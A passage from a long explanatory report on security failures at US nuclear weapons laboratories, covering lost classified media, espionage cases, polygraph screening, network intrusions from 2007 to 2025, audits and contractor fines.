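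After the breach, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman asked Brooks to resign as head of NNSA in January 2007, citing continuing security problems. That July the department proposed to fine the University of California $3 million over the breach and its successor as operating contractor, Los Alamos National Security, $300,000. The proposed fines totaled less than the $5.8 million penalty that NNSA had imposed on the university after the incident involving two nonexistent disks. That earlier penalty was for wider failings in the control of classified material.

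### E-mails and missing computers

Sensitive information also leaked from Los Alamos by e-mail. In July 2004 the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported that laboratory employees had sent 17 e-mails containing classified information over an unsecured network in the previous months, according to Nextgov. In January 2007 a Los Alamos contractor sent sensitive information about nuclear materials over open e-mail. The department took this so seriously that someone interrupted a senior official at a White House event to tell him or her, eWeek reported.

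Diskless computers cannot stop a scientist from typing a secret from memory into an ordinary message. The sender may not realise that a detail is classified, or that two unclassified facts become classified when they appear together. Software can search outgoing messages for suspicious words, but it will miss a secret expressed in ordinary language.

By early 2009, thieves had taken three computers from a Los Alamos employee's home. The laboratory had lost 13 computers to theft or carelessness in 12 months, and another 67 were missing, according to an NNSA memo that the Project on Government Oversight released that February. The Inspector General had warned about the problem five years earlier. Route Fifty's *Auditors rip Los Alamos over lax PC controls* (2004) described weak controls over classified and unclassified notebook computers, and the laboratory had promised to strengthen the controls.

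NNSA's main complaint in 2009 was that Los Alamos had treated the loss of computers as a property-management matter. The laboratory had collected little information about what was on the machines, whether the data was encrypted or whether a thief could use them to get into its network, so NNSA called the extent of the risk "at best unclear". The number of missing machines does not show that any classified data was lost, but the laboratory could not easily show that none had been. NNSA ordered it to treat the loss of any computer that could store data as a cyber-security concern.

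## Spies, foreign contacts and lie-detector screening

Carelessness explains most of the lapses at Los Alamos between 2003 and 2009. Deliberate disclosure is harder to prevent, because a scientist with legitimate access can memorise secrets and pass them on. Three scientists who worked at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, Peter Lee and Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, admitted giving nuclear secrets to people they believed were acting for a foreign government. A fourth, Turab Lookman, admitted lying about his dealings with a Chinese recruitment programme.

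### Four admitted cases

Fuchs, a German physicist, fled to Britain in 1933 and received clearance to work on its atomic project in 1941. By the time he became a British citizen the following year, he had offered his services to the Soviet embassy in London, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. He later moved to Los Alamos, where he gave the Soviets detailed information about the atomic bomb, including sketches and dimensions. He also told them about work on the hydrogen bomb. In his confession, quoted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had at first meant to reveal only that work on an atomic bomb was under way.

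The Nuclear Museum cites expert estimates that Fuchs brought the first Soviet atomic test forward by one to two years. American codebreakers exposed him in 1949 by decrypting Soviet cables in the Venona project. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history article, the British security service, MI5, then interviewed him several times, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in March 1950.

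Peter Lee, a naturalised US citizen, worked on laser fusion at Lawrence Livermore and then at Los Alamos. Senator Arlen Specter's *Reports On The Cases Of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (2001) describes Peter Lee's confession. In January 1985 a scientist from China's nuclear weapons academy met him in a Beijing hotel room, said he had classified questions, and suggested that Lee could answer by nodding. The questions were about hohlraums, small cavities in which lasers imitate conditions inside a nuclear explosion. The next day Lee spent two hours answering questions from a group of Chinese weapons scientists. In May 1997, by then working for the defence contractor TRW, he lectured in China on using radar to find submerged submarines.

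The FBI had been investigating Peter Lee for about six years and had hidden a microphone in his home. He had described the 1997 trip as a holiday at his own expense. When agents questioned this, he asked a Chinese official for receipts, and the FBI concluded from his e-mails and calls that the receipts were false. On 7 October 1997 an FBI examiner told him that he had failed a lie-detector test, and he confessed on video. He pleaded guilty that December to attempting to pass on defence information in 1985 and to making a false statement about the later trip. A judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house, 3,000 hours of community service and a $20,000 fine.

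People who worked on the case disagreed about the harm. *Testimony of Thomas L. Cook* (2000), a damage assessment by a Los Alamos weapons specialist, explained that the 1985 information included a way to interpret temperature measurements inside a hohlraum. Such techniques help a country that is testing weapons progress from rudimentary warheads to advanced ones. But the government had declassified the document in 1996, and a Justice Department lawyer thought this made the most serious espionage charge too difficult to prove. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Scientists Defend Southland Spy*, a group of Chinese scientists wrote that Lee had discussed only published research, but his own confession contradicts them. Specter was right that the 1996 declassification did not make the 1985 disclosure harmless, since the information could have saved China years of work. But nobody has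 shown publicly what Chinese designers did with it.

Mascheroni, a physicist originally from Argentina, had left Los Alamos in 1988. In 2007 he failed to persuade Congress to hold a hearing on the management of the nuclear stockpile. The indictment, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Los Alamos Physicist Charged with Selling Nuke Info*, alleged that he then spoke of the American government becoming his enemy. In March 2008 an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official began talking to him. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos Charged with Transmitting Classified Nuclear Weapons Data* (2010), Mascheroni said he could help Venezuela build a bomb within ten years. He left a disk containing a coded 132-page plan at a post office box and named a fee of $793,000. The agent paid him $20,000.

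The Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plead Guilty* reports that Mascheroni admitted communicating Restricted Data and keeping classified information at home. His wife, Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni, who had worked at the laboratory until 2010, admitted conspiring with him. He was sentenced to five years in prison and she to a year and a day, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison* (2015). The only recipient was the FBI, and prosecutors did not accuse Venezuela of seeking anything. The sting proved that Mascheroni would sell secrets to a buyer who approached him, but not that he would have found a real buyer.

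Lookman concealed his relationship with the Thousand Talents Program, which China set up in 2008 to recruit leading scientists from abroad. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on any secret. In June 2018 a counterintelligence investigator at Los Alamos asked him whether the programme had recruited him or he had applied to it. He said no, although he had applied and the programme had accepted him, for pay, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico's *Former scientist from Los Alamos National Laboratory pleads guilty in federal court* (2020). The indictment also alleged that he had lied on an electronic form in 2017, the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported. When prosecutors announced his plea, they did not say how investigators knew the truth. He received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Employee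 At Los Alamos National Laboratory Sentenced To Probation*.

In the three cases of disclosure, the decisive evidence came from codebreaking, surveillance and an undercover agent. Better locks and inventories would have made little difference. Peter Lee answered questions from memory, and Mascheroni had been away from the laboratory for 20 years.

### Checks on visitors and staff

The department's laboratories host many foreign researchers, mainly for unclassified work. Before a visit, officials are supposed to confirm that the visitor has a valid passport and visa. Counterintelligence staff must review any visitor who will use sensitive systems or data before access is given. A laboratory official must then monitor the visitor, and the site should cancel the visitor's badge when the work ends.

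Inspector General Gregory Friedman found failures at several of these steps in a review for Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman, which the journalist George Lobsenz described. Some officials had not checked immigration papers or had skipped the counterintelligence review. At one laboratory, 14 of the 27 foreign visitors whose records inspectors examined still had access they no longer needed. One visitor entered a laboratory twice outside normal hours in the month after officials revoked his assignment. His badge still worked, although his background check had expired four months before these visits. Nobody at the site could explain what he had been doing there.

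One NNSA laboratory also let visitors from countries the department considered low-risk bring their own laptops. The visitors were not supposed to connect them to the internal network, but counterintelligence staff worried they could do so and download data or plant malicious software. Friedman did not report that anyone had done this, and Lobsenz mentions no stolen secrets. The after-hours visits are more troubling than a missing form because the laboratory could not reconstruct them.

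Friedman found similar weaknesses in the department's control of its own staff. He checked 199 of the 969 people at headquarters with access to a closely restricted class of intelligence and found 17 who had left or changed jobs and no longer needed it. One had stayed on the access list for about six years after leaving.

Research can also reach foreign governments through publication. The State Department's arms export rules cover technical data as well as weapons, so a laboratory may need approval before it publishes a paper. In February 2024 someone complained to the Inspector General's hotline that NNSA laboratories were breaking these rules. Inspectors examined three papers from Los Alamos and one from Lawrence Livermore and did not substantiate the allegation, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration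 Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025). The Los Alamos papers did contain controlled information, but a Pentagon review office had approved their release, which qualified them for an exemption. Lawrence Livermore's reviewers had found nothing controlled in its paper.

The inspectors were nevertheless concerned about the exemption. NNSA officials said the Pentagon office could judge whether a paper endangered national security but had no authority to interpret the export rules. They had advised laboratories to go to the State Department instead, but could not order them to. The inspectors recommended asking the State Department for a formal opinion, and NNSA agreed. Their finding clears four papers but is little evidence about the rest of the laboratories' output. Los Alamos alone produced more than 12,000 journal publications in 2024 and sent 94 of them to the Pentagon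 office.

### Former Los Alamos scientists in China

A scientist can also take expertise abroad legally by changing jobs. *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a study by the private intelligence company Strider Technologies, identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Strider's Greg Levesque told Federal News Network that the idea came from a newspaper article that described such a "club" without naming its members. The company used open sources, including Chinese job advertisements, patents and university web pages.

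Fifteen of the 162 had been permanent staff, 98 postdoctoral researchers and 49 visiting scholars. Chinese government talent programmes selected at least 90 of the 113 staff and postdoctoral researchers. At least ten of the younger researchers had come to Los Alamos with Chinese state funding that required them to return to China.

Strider's most prominent example is Chen Shiyi, an expert on turbulence who spent the 1990s at Los Alamos. He later directed a Peking University laboratory that helped develop China's hypersonic glide vehicle, a weapon that manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. He also became president of a university in Shenzhen that now employs at least 15 former Los Alamos scientists. One of them, Zhao Yusheng, had held a Q clearance and led a project on very hard materials for the noses of warheads that penetrate deep underground. A postdoctoral researcher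 whom Zhao had sponsored, He Duanwei, filed a Chinese defence patent on a similar technology in 2007.

Strider thinks He Duanwei probably used or reproduced Los Alamos research. That is plausible, but Zhao had discussed the work in a 2004 Los Alamos journal article, which Strider itself quotes, so the patent does not show that anyone took a secret. Strider acknowledged that it was not suggesting illegal activity by anyone it named, and that the postdoctoral researchers and visitors who made up nine-tenths of its list had no access to the most sensitive work.

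Public careers cannot show what a scientist learned at Los Alamos as opposed to in graduate school or later jobs. The study also has no comparison group, so it does not establish how many Chinese scientists at Los Alamos stayed in the United States, or how many returnees from ordinary universities went into weapons work. Talent programmes may have selected such a high proportion of the scientists in the study only because China recruits people with impressive CVs. The list is probably incomplete, however, because information about Thousand Talents began to disappear from Chinese websites in 2018.

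Strider's evidence shows that China benefited from people Los Alamos had trained, and that Chinese officials had planned for this. A letter from the Office of Rep. Waltz (2022) went further, saying that all 162 had returned "to support the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), whereas Strider had written that they returned to support various research programmes.

### The polygraph programme

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers yes-or-no questions. If the person reacts more strongly to the important questions than to control questions, the examiner treats this as a sign of deception. Until 1999 the Energy Department used the test only to investigate particular events. That March, while the Wen Ho Lee case was in the news, it began screening about 800 employees who were not suspected of anything. Examiners asked about espionage, sabotage,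 terrorism, leaks and unauthorised foreign contacts.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, Congress extended the polygraph programme to 13,000 employees in late 1999 and expanded it again the next year, although Energy Secretary Bill Richardson thought 800 was enough. The programme eventually covered an estimated 20,000 or more people. Many laboratory scientists objected that the method had no sound scientific basis, and in 2001 Congress told the department to take account of a National Academy of Sciences review then under way.

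### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), used a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies, to show why polygraph screening works badly. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The research gave no reason to expect accuracy that high.

An examiner has to decide how strong a reaction counts as a failure. A low threshold catches more spies but also fails more honest people who are merely nervous. The council worked out the results for two thresholds:

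| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| High, to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the low threshold, the test catches 80 per cent of the ten spies and wrongly fails 16 per cent of the 9,990 loyal employees. That is eight spies and about 1,598 loyal employees, so the probability that someone who fails is a spy is about 0.5 per cent. Investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal employees for every spy they found, and would still miss two spies.

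Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms to 39 but lets eight of the ten spies through. The test then classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

The problem is that spies are rare. If investigators already thought a suspect had a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, failing the same test at the low threshold would raise that to about 83 per cent. A polygraph can therefore be more useful in a specific investigation, like Peter Lee's, than in screening a whole workforce. Questions about a particular event are also less ambiguous than asking whether someone has ever revealed a secret.

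Supporters of the polygraph cite studies that put its accuracy at between 80 and 98 per cent. In this example, even a test that was 98 per cent accurate for both spies and loyal employees would fail about 200 loyal people, or 20 for every spy. The National Research Council called the evidence for polygraph accuracy "scanty and scientifically weak". Most of the studies it relied on used mock crimes, in which the volunteers had little to lose. Real spies may also learn to control their reactions.

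A better argument for screening is that people who believe in the test may confess or decide not to spy. The National Research Council accepted that screening probably had some value of this kind. A panel that reviewed counterintelligence at the weapons laboratories for a House committee in 2000 went further and called the polygraph essential, while conceding that its results were not definitive. But confidence in the test can also make officials relax, as it did when examiners first reported that Wen Ho Lee had passed. The council also warned that managers might stall the careers of many loyal employees to improve their chance of catching one spy, and it concluded that the department should not rely on polygraphs to screen employees.

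Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham at first decided to keep the lie-detector programme, and senators from both parties objected. The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) then replaced the old rules. Most people would take the test only for a specific reason, such as signs of an unreported foreign relationship, although the department kept some random tests. It expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007.

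The system was much the same in July 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered persons subject to a CI evaluation and polygraph*. Employees with regular access to Top Secret data or certain intelligence must undergo a counterintelligence evaluation at least every five years, and the department can add a polygraph if the evaluation reveals worrying foreign connections. Random tests can also cover administrators of classified computer systems, who may have access to more files than any scientist. The hard drives that disappeared in 2000 were classified as Secret Restricted Data, yet a weapon designer who handles only data at that level can avoid the five-yearly evaluation unless a manager adds the post to the list.

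### Openness as a security asset

Some of the evidence about foreign recruitment supports keeping the laboratories open to foreign-born scientists. Chen and Zhao contributed to American research for years before they left. Zhao won grants worth $19.8 million at Los Alamos, some of them for weapons research. Friedman acknowledged that many of the department's programmes benefited from foreign collaboration. Contact with foreign scientists can also provide intelligence, such as Sylvia Lee's reports to the FBI about Chinese visitors. If the laboratories treat foreign-born scientists as suspects, some of the best will work elsewhere, possibly for a rival.

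Secrecy also loses value as other countries make the same discoveries. Cook noted that some of the technology Peter Lee worked on had become unclassified because of academic progress in fusion research. Scientists at a laboratory cut off from that research would be slower to notice which secrets were no longer worth protecting.

The argument against open scientific exchange is that it benefits one country more than the other when that country's government pays scientists to learn abroad and obliges them to return. Friedman also pointed out that sensitive national security work increasingly depended on unclassified science, so keeping visitors away from classified files does not remove the risk. According to Strider, the Energy Department has acknowledged cases outside Los Alamos in which researchers passed export-controlled work to China through visiting students and scholars.

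This is a good reason to examine who pays a visitor and what the visitor has promised in return, but a much weaker reason to judge people by where they were born. Nearly all foreign-born scientists are loyal, so suspicion based on birthplace would produce even more false alarms for each spy than the polygraph does. A ban on foreign visitors would not have stopped Peter Lee or the Mascheronis, because all three were US citizens with access to secrets. In 2019 the department began barring its scientists from foreign governments' talent programmes, a rule based on a scientist's obligations rather than nationality.

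## Break-ins and weak controls on laboratory networks

A foreign government can also take information from a laboratory without recruiting anyone who works there. Since 2007 hackers have broken into unclassified networks at several of the department's laboratories, and in 2025 systems at NNSA were breached. Nobody has shown publicly that hackers reached a classified network in these break-ins, but the unclassified networks hold plenty of information that a foreign weapons programme or intelligence service would want.

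### Open, internal and classified networks

In 2008, according to GAO, Los Alamos had an open network that supported its presence on the internet and was supposed to hold nothing sensitive. Employees did their ordinary work on an internal network, the "protected-unclassified network", which had more than 25,000 devices and 13,000 users. Smaller networks let outside scientists share computing projects and let visitors check their e-mail. The classified network was separate from all of these, but that separation offers no protection if people do classified work on unapproved computers. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) describes a suspected breach of this kind at a Santa Barbara laboratory.

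GAO called the internal network the clear target of sophisticated attacks. At Los Alamos, the network held export-controlled research, information about naval reactors, companies' trade secrets, and the Social Security numbers and biometric records of staff and visitors. It also held "unclassified controlled nuclear information", sensitive details that the government restricts but does not classify.

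Some of the stolen data is directly useful to a foreign government. An export-controlled file may save a weapons programme some work. Personal data can help an intelligence service decide whom to approach and write a message that the person will believe. Stolen passwords let an intruder log in as an employee, and most of the laboratory's defences will then treat the intruder as one.

Ordinary records can also be revealing in bulk. One purchase order or travel booking shows little about a programme, but several thousand may show which projects are growing, who works on them and what equipment they need. An intruder who copies a file server gets all of these records at once. The emergency team's hard drives posed the same danger in 2000.

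### Phishing at Oak Ridge, 2007 and 2011

On 29 October 2007 employees at Oak Ridge began to receive fake e-mails with attachments. One announced a scientific conference, and another was a purported notice of a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission. According to CBS News' *Phishing At Top Lab Lands A Big One*, about 1,100 messages arrived in at least seven waves, and staff opened the attachments in 11 cases, which let the attackers in. They may have copied a database with the name, birth date and Social Security number of every visitor to the laboratory between 1990 and 2004.

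Oak Ridge disclosed the attack on 6 December, more than five weeks after the first e-mail, and wrote to about 12,000 people whose data might have been stolen. A spokesman said the attackers had not reached classified data or the laboratory's supercomputer, then the second fastest in the world.

Attackers targeted other laboratories in the same weeks. According to Nextgov's *National labs suffer cybersecurity breaches* (2007), Los Alamos told its staff on 9 November that intruders had got into a few computers on its unclassified network, and a representative later acknowledged that "a significant amount of data was removed". The laboratory would not say what kind. Lawrence Livermore received about 1,000 similar e-mails and said its filters had caught them all. Federal officials quoted in ABC News' *Hackers Launch Cyberattack on Federal Labs* (2007) believed the attacks came from China, but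 investigators could not tell whether a government or a private group was responsible.

The Los Alamos theft was potentially more serious than the Oak Ridge theft because of what the Los Alamos internal network held, but Oak Ridge told the public far more. How much the public knows about the scale of a break-in therefore depends partly on how much the victim chooses to disclose.

In April 2011 attackers tried Oak Ridge again, with an e-mail that looked like an announcement about staff benefits. It went to about 530 employees, and 57 clicked on the link, according to Silicon UK. The link downloaded malware that exploited an unpatched flaw in some Windows computers. One employee's account had extensive rights on other machines, which let the malware spread, according to Hartman in *Protecting Accelerator Control Systems in the Face of Sophisticated Cyber Attacks*. Hartman worked at Oak Ridge's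 Spallation Neutron Source, a particle accelerator used for research.

Oak Ridge noticed the intrusion after four days and chose to watch it for several more. Watching can help defenders find all the infected machines before the attacker knows they have noticed, but the attacker may steal data in the meantime. On 15 April, just over a week after the first e-mail, the laboratory cut its staff off from the internet because malware was trying to send data out. E-mail returned on 19 April without attachments, and general internet access returned on 1 May.

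How much data the attackers took is uncertain. Silicon UK reported a "few megabytes", while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* puts the loss at about one gigabyte and names China as the suspected sponsor. The lower figure dates from the first days of the investigation and may have been incomplete. The difference matters because the weapons files Wen Ho Lee copied came to only about 800 megabytes. A spokeswoman quoted by Route Fifty (2011) said the malware was set up to collect technical information, but nobody has published a list of what it found.

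Oak Ridge employees later disagreed about whether the laboratory had disconnected itself from the internet. Hartman wrote that it had, but Hicks (2012), in *ORNL Minimal Internet Experience*, told network specialists from other laboratories that it had not, because the supercomputing centre and some projects had kept their connections. The two accounts are compatible if Hartman was describing what ordinary users experienced. One of Hicks's main lessons was that business systems were too closely connected to research systems, research groups to each other, and administrators' accounts to everything.

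The accelerator benefited from better separation. Its control network connected to the rest of the laboratory through a single firewall, so staff could isolate it completely soon after the discovery, and the machine ran normally throughout. But specialists could no longer log in from elsewhere to repair it, and Hartman noted that isolation made people more eager to carry data in and out on portable devices. Such devices can also carry malware, and the weapons laboratories had spent the previous decade trying to get rid of them.

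### Pacific Northwest and Jefferson Lab, 2011

Two break-ins at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington state, came to light on 1 July 2011. The laboratory's chief information officer, Jerry Johnson, was unusually open about them.

The first began at a public web server that had only minimal protection because it contained nothing secret. It ran on Adobe ColdFusion, which the laboratory seldom used and so paid little attention to. According to Dark Reading's *Attack On Pacific Northwest National Lab Started At Public Web Servers*, the attackers broke in and planted code that infected visitors' computers through a flaw in Adobe's Flash software. Some of those visitors were employees on the internal network, who assumed that the laboratory protected all its servers equally well. The attackers explored the network from these employees' workstations for weeks, though Johnson said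 they never gained wider access.

The second break-in was more dangerous and started at another laboratory, which Johnson did not name. The two laboratories shared a domain controller, a server that checks passwords and controls what each account may do. According to Dark Reading's *7 Lessons*, attackers used phishing at the other laboratory to obtain an administrator's account and used it to take control of the shared server. Pacific Northwest's own phishing defences did not help, because the intruders used a valid account from a partner it trusted.

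An alarm sounded when the second group of attackers tried to give an account more privileges. Within hours Pacific Northwest had shut down internet access, e-mail, voicemail, its wireless network and most other internal services, and its security team spent the holiday weekend rebuilding the controller. The laboratory said the attackers had not accessed any classified or sensitive information. This is plausible for the second attack, given the quick reaction, but the first group had been inside the network for weeks.

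Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility (Jefferson Lab) in Virginia discovered a related attack a day earlier. A spokesman told Dark Reading that the laboratory had detected it "early", but the timeline in *Jefferson Lab Cyber Security Event* (Morris and Kowalski, 2012) contradicts him. Attackers compromised two of the laboratory's web servers on 24 May and studied the network for five weeks. On 28 June they gained administrator rights over the Windows systems, and they sent data out in the early hours of the 29th or 30th. Staff detected the attack on the morning of 30 June, 37 days after it began, when the data had already been stolen.

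Jefferson Lab blocked most internet traffic, changed every password and reissued every smart card. It did not restore all its web services until mid-August. Morris and Kowalski concluded that the firewalls between parts of the network had worked, but that the laboratory also needed to divide up its Windows systems and the servers that checked users' identities. Separating networks offers little protection if the same administrator's password works on all of them.

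Johnson similarly argued for protecting the data itself as well as the perimeter. The 2011 attackers used at least three ways in, so a laboratory that blocked one could still have been breached through another. Limiting what a single account could reach would have reduced the damage at Oak Ridge and Jefferson Lab, however the attackers got in.

### The 2025 SharePoint attacks

In July 2025 hackers around the world exploited flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft program that organisations use to store and share documents. The SolarWinds compromise of 2020, which affected agencies across the government, also came through widely used commercial software. The SharePoint attack worked against servers that organisations ran themselves, without anyone having to click on anything. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, quoted by ProPublica, warned that intruders could read everything on such a server and run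 their own programs on it.

Microsoft had already tried to fix one of the flaws, but its patch did not fully work, according to teiss' *US Fermilab hit in cyberattack targeting Microsoft's SharePoint, Bloomberg News reports*. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reported that, according to the company, three Chinese groups it calls Linen Typhoon, Violet Typhoon and Storm-2603 were using the flaws as early as 7 July. The Energy Department's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, confirmed that attackers had breached NNSA's network and said the attack began affecting the department on Friday 18 July, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). A person with knowledge of the matter said other parts of the department were also compromised, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached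 in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025).

Dietderich said the department was "minimally impacted" and that "at this time" it knew of no sensitive or classified information the attackers had compromised. The department attributed the limited impact to its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, which left it with fewer servers of its own to attack. This explanation is reasonable, but the assurance came within days of the breach, and Jefferson Lab's first public statement in 2011 had proved too favourable. The department also did not establish in its early statements how long the intruders had been inside NNSA's systems.

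A department spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that attackers had tried to get into Fermilab's SharePoint servers, but that staff identified them quickly and no sensitive data was accessed (*Lab Once Key to God Particle Research Hit by SharePoint Hack*, 2025). The servers were back online by 30 July.

The attackers also reached the Kansas City National Security Campus, an NNSA plant that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in the US stockpile. Accounts of the date conflict. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* dates the exploitation to 18 July, the day before Microsoft released new patches. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, which summarises a report by the trade publication CSO, dates it to August and mentions Chinese state hackers and Russian criminals as possible culprits.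 The date matters because the plant had no complete fix available on 18 July, whereas an August intrusion would mean it had gone weeks without installing one.

### GAO's tests at Los Alamos

Auditors look for weaknesses directly, whereas a break-in exposes only the ones the attacker used, and only if somebody notices it. GAO began examining the internal network at Los Alamos in May 2007, about six months before the data theft there, and published its results in September 2008. Its staff visited the site and ran their own tests of the network's defences.

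They found weaknesses in five areas: user identification, encryption, monitoring, software upkeep and physical protection. Some of these undermined otherwise strong controls. For example, an employee needed a PIN and a one-time code from a token to enter the network, which protects well against stolen passwords. Once inside, however, the employee could set up a simple password that gave access to e-mail and shared files without the token. Administrators also shared default passwords for some network equipment and sent commands to internal firewalls without encryption.

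Los Alamos scanned its network often but left out sensitive applications such as databases. It had missed a critical operating system patch, and its e-mail system still accepted attachment types that could install malicious software. GAO also found signs, visible from the street, that identified buildings containing network equipment. The laboratory corrected some faults during the visits and accepted others. A former security chief said that checking every car was not feasible.

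GAO was also concerned about who had legitimate access. Of the 688 foreign nationals who could use the internal network in May 2008, 301 came from countries the department considered sensitive, including China, India and Russia, and a significant number could log in remotely. The laboratory said the proportion with remote access had been falling for five years. GAO did not accuse any of the 688 of misusing the network.

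The auditors made 52 recommendations, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2008), and put 41 of them in a restricted report because they dealt with specific technical faults. The department's own inspectors had already reported many of the problems. Los Alamos had spent $51.4 million on protecting the network between 2001 and 2007 and said this was too little. NNSA replied that the laboratory had not justified its requests for more, and that earlier requests were not based on a proper assessment of threats. Both complaints may have been fair, since GAO found that the laboratory had left the results of its own vulnerability tests out of its latest risk assessment.

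A second audit, in 2009, examined the classified network. GAO found weaknesses in much the same areas, including how the laboratory authorised users and encrypted classified information, Defense Daily reported. Each division managed its own computers on the network, which produced what GAO called a "patchwork" of practices, according to Route Fifty's *Security lacking for Los Alamos classified network, GAO says* (2009). NNSA had the equivalent of two full-time staff overseeing this work. Insiders could have exploited these faults more easily than outsiders, who would have had trouble getting past the main barrier to the network.

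### Livermore's classified systems

For its 2011 audit of Lawrence Livermore, the DOE Office of Inspector General read security plans and interviewed officials but did not test any computers, according to its report *Security Planning for National Security Information Systems at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2011). A security plan lists the protections on a classified system and explains how they work. A federal official relies on it when deciding whether the risk of running the system is acceptable.

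Three of the four plans were incomplete. One described monthly backups for diskless computers that handled Secret Restricted Data, but did not specify where the laboratory kept the backups or in what form. A separate plan covering protections common to many systems did not fully describe more than 25 of them.

The contractor had also changed a system for monitoring nuclear explosions without federal approval. It recorded ten changes and judged two of them significant for security. The auditors thought another two were also significant. The federal official had approved none of them and was unfamiliar with the forms. The plan for the system still described a building that no longer existed.

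NNSA was partly at fault. It had not updated its policy since May 2008, so the rules it gave its laboratories lacked about 32 per cent of the protections that government standards required. It had also suspended assessments of its sites for six months from December 2009 while it designed a new approach to oversight.

NNSA objected that the auditors had reviewed only paperwork and could not draw conclusions about the laboratory's overall approach to risk. Security Magazine's *Report Says Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Needs More Cyber Security* (2011) also reported a spokesman's statement that no classified information had been compromised. The objection is fair for the incomplete descriptions, since a protection can work even if nobody has described it properly. It is weaker for the unapproved changes, because the official responsible for accepting the risk did not know what risks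 he was accepting. The Inspector General had found similar problems in 2008, when five of six audited sites had left risks out of their security plans.

### The 2026 audits and the limits of counting

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), published in March, has the most recent figures for the department's unclassified systems. The Inspector General issued 33 cybersecurity findings during fiscal year 2025, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. Thirty of the findings came with 73 new recommendations, and the other three were already being followed up through separate reports. Managers at two locations rejected nine recommendations, but the Inspector General kept them open.

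Weak access control was a prominent problem, especially in the department's financial systems. Managers had not recognised the risk of leaving people with access they did not need. The Inspector General withheld the details as sensitive. The public version does not identify the sites tested or give their number, so readers cannot tell how many of the 33 findings concern a weapons laboratory.

In May 2026 the accounting firm KPMG completed an audit of the department's overall management of cybersecurity, summarised in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). KPMG identified eight areas for improvement and made 11 recommendations, all of which the department accepted. Some contracts and policies were out of date, so contractors were not always bound by current federal requirements. The department also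 lacked a complete inventory of its information systems, which makes it harder to find every server running faulty software within hours, as officials must in an emergency like the SharePoint attack.

Audits like these measure how well selected controls meet a written standard. The number of findings depends on how many sites the auditors visit, what they examine and how they group the faults. GAO's 52 recommendations in 2008 concerned one network at one laboratory, while the Inspector General's 73 covered an undisclosed number of sites, so the larger total does not show that security has deteriorated. The findings also vary in seriousness, and those at Livermore ranged from a vague description of fire protection to unapproved changes in a classified system.

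To estimate the probability of theft, an analyst would also need to know how often capable attackers try and how often a given weakness lets them in. Los Alamos deflected more than 10 million probes a month in 2007, but that total is a poor guide to the few serious attempts. Attackers can also combine weaknesses. The 2011 malware spread through Oak Ridge because an employee clicked on a link, a computer had an unpatched flaw and one account had too many rights. A site with three faults that an attacker can use in sequence may be in more danger than a site with thirty unrelated ones. Audits also couldn't have listed the SharePoint flaws before someone discovered them.

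Repeat findings are more informative than totals because they concern problems managers already knew about. Thirteen of the 33 findings for 2025, about 39 per cent, were repeats. Some may reflect repairs that take longer than a year, but an attacker can still use the fault until the repair is finished.

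## Classified-information violations and fines since 2016

A federal regulation, 10 CFR Part 824, allows the Energy Department to fine contractors that mishandle classified information, whereas auditors can only recommend fixes. The department has used this power sparingly since 2016, and it often opens a formal investigation more than a year after the contractor found the problem.

### From a report to a fine

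A case usually starts when a contractor's staff discover a problem, report it as an incident of security concern and hold an inquiry. They then record in a department database that the incident is closed. The Office of Enforcement, part of the Office of Enterprise Assessments, may then conduct a fact-finding review, sometimes visiting the site. If it decides to go further, it sends the contractor a notice of investigation. Officials have not yet decided that anyone broke a rule when they send the notice.

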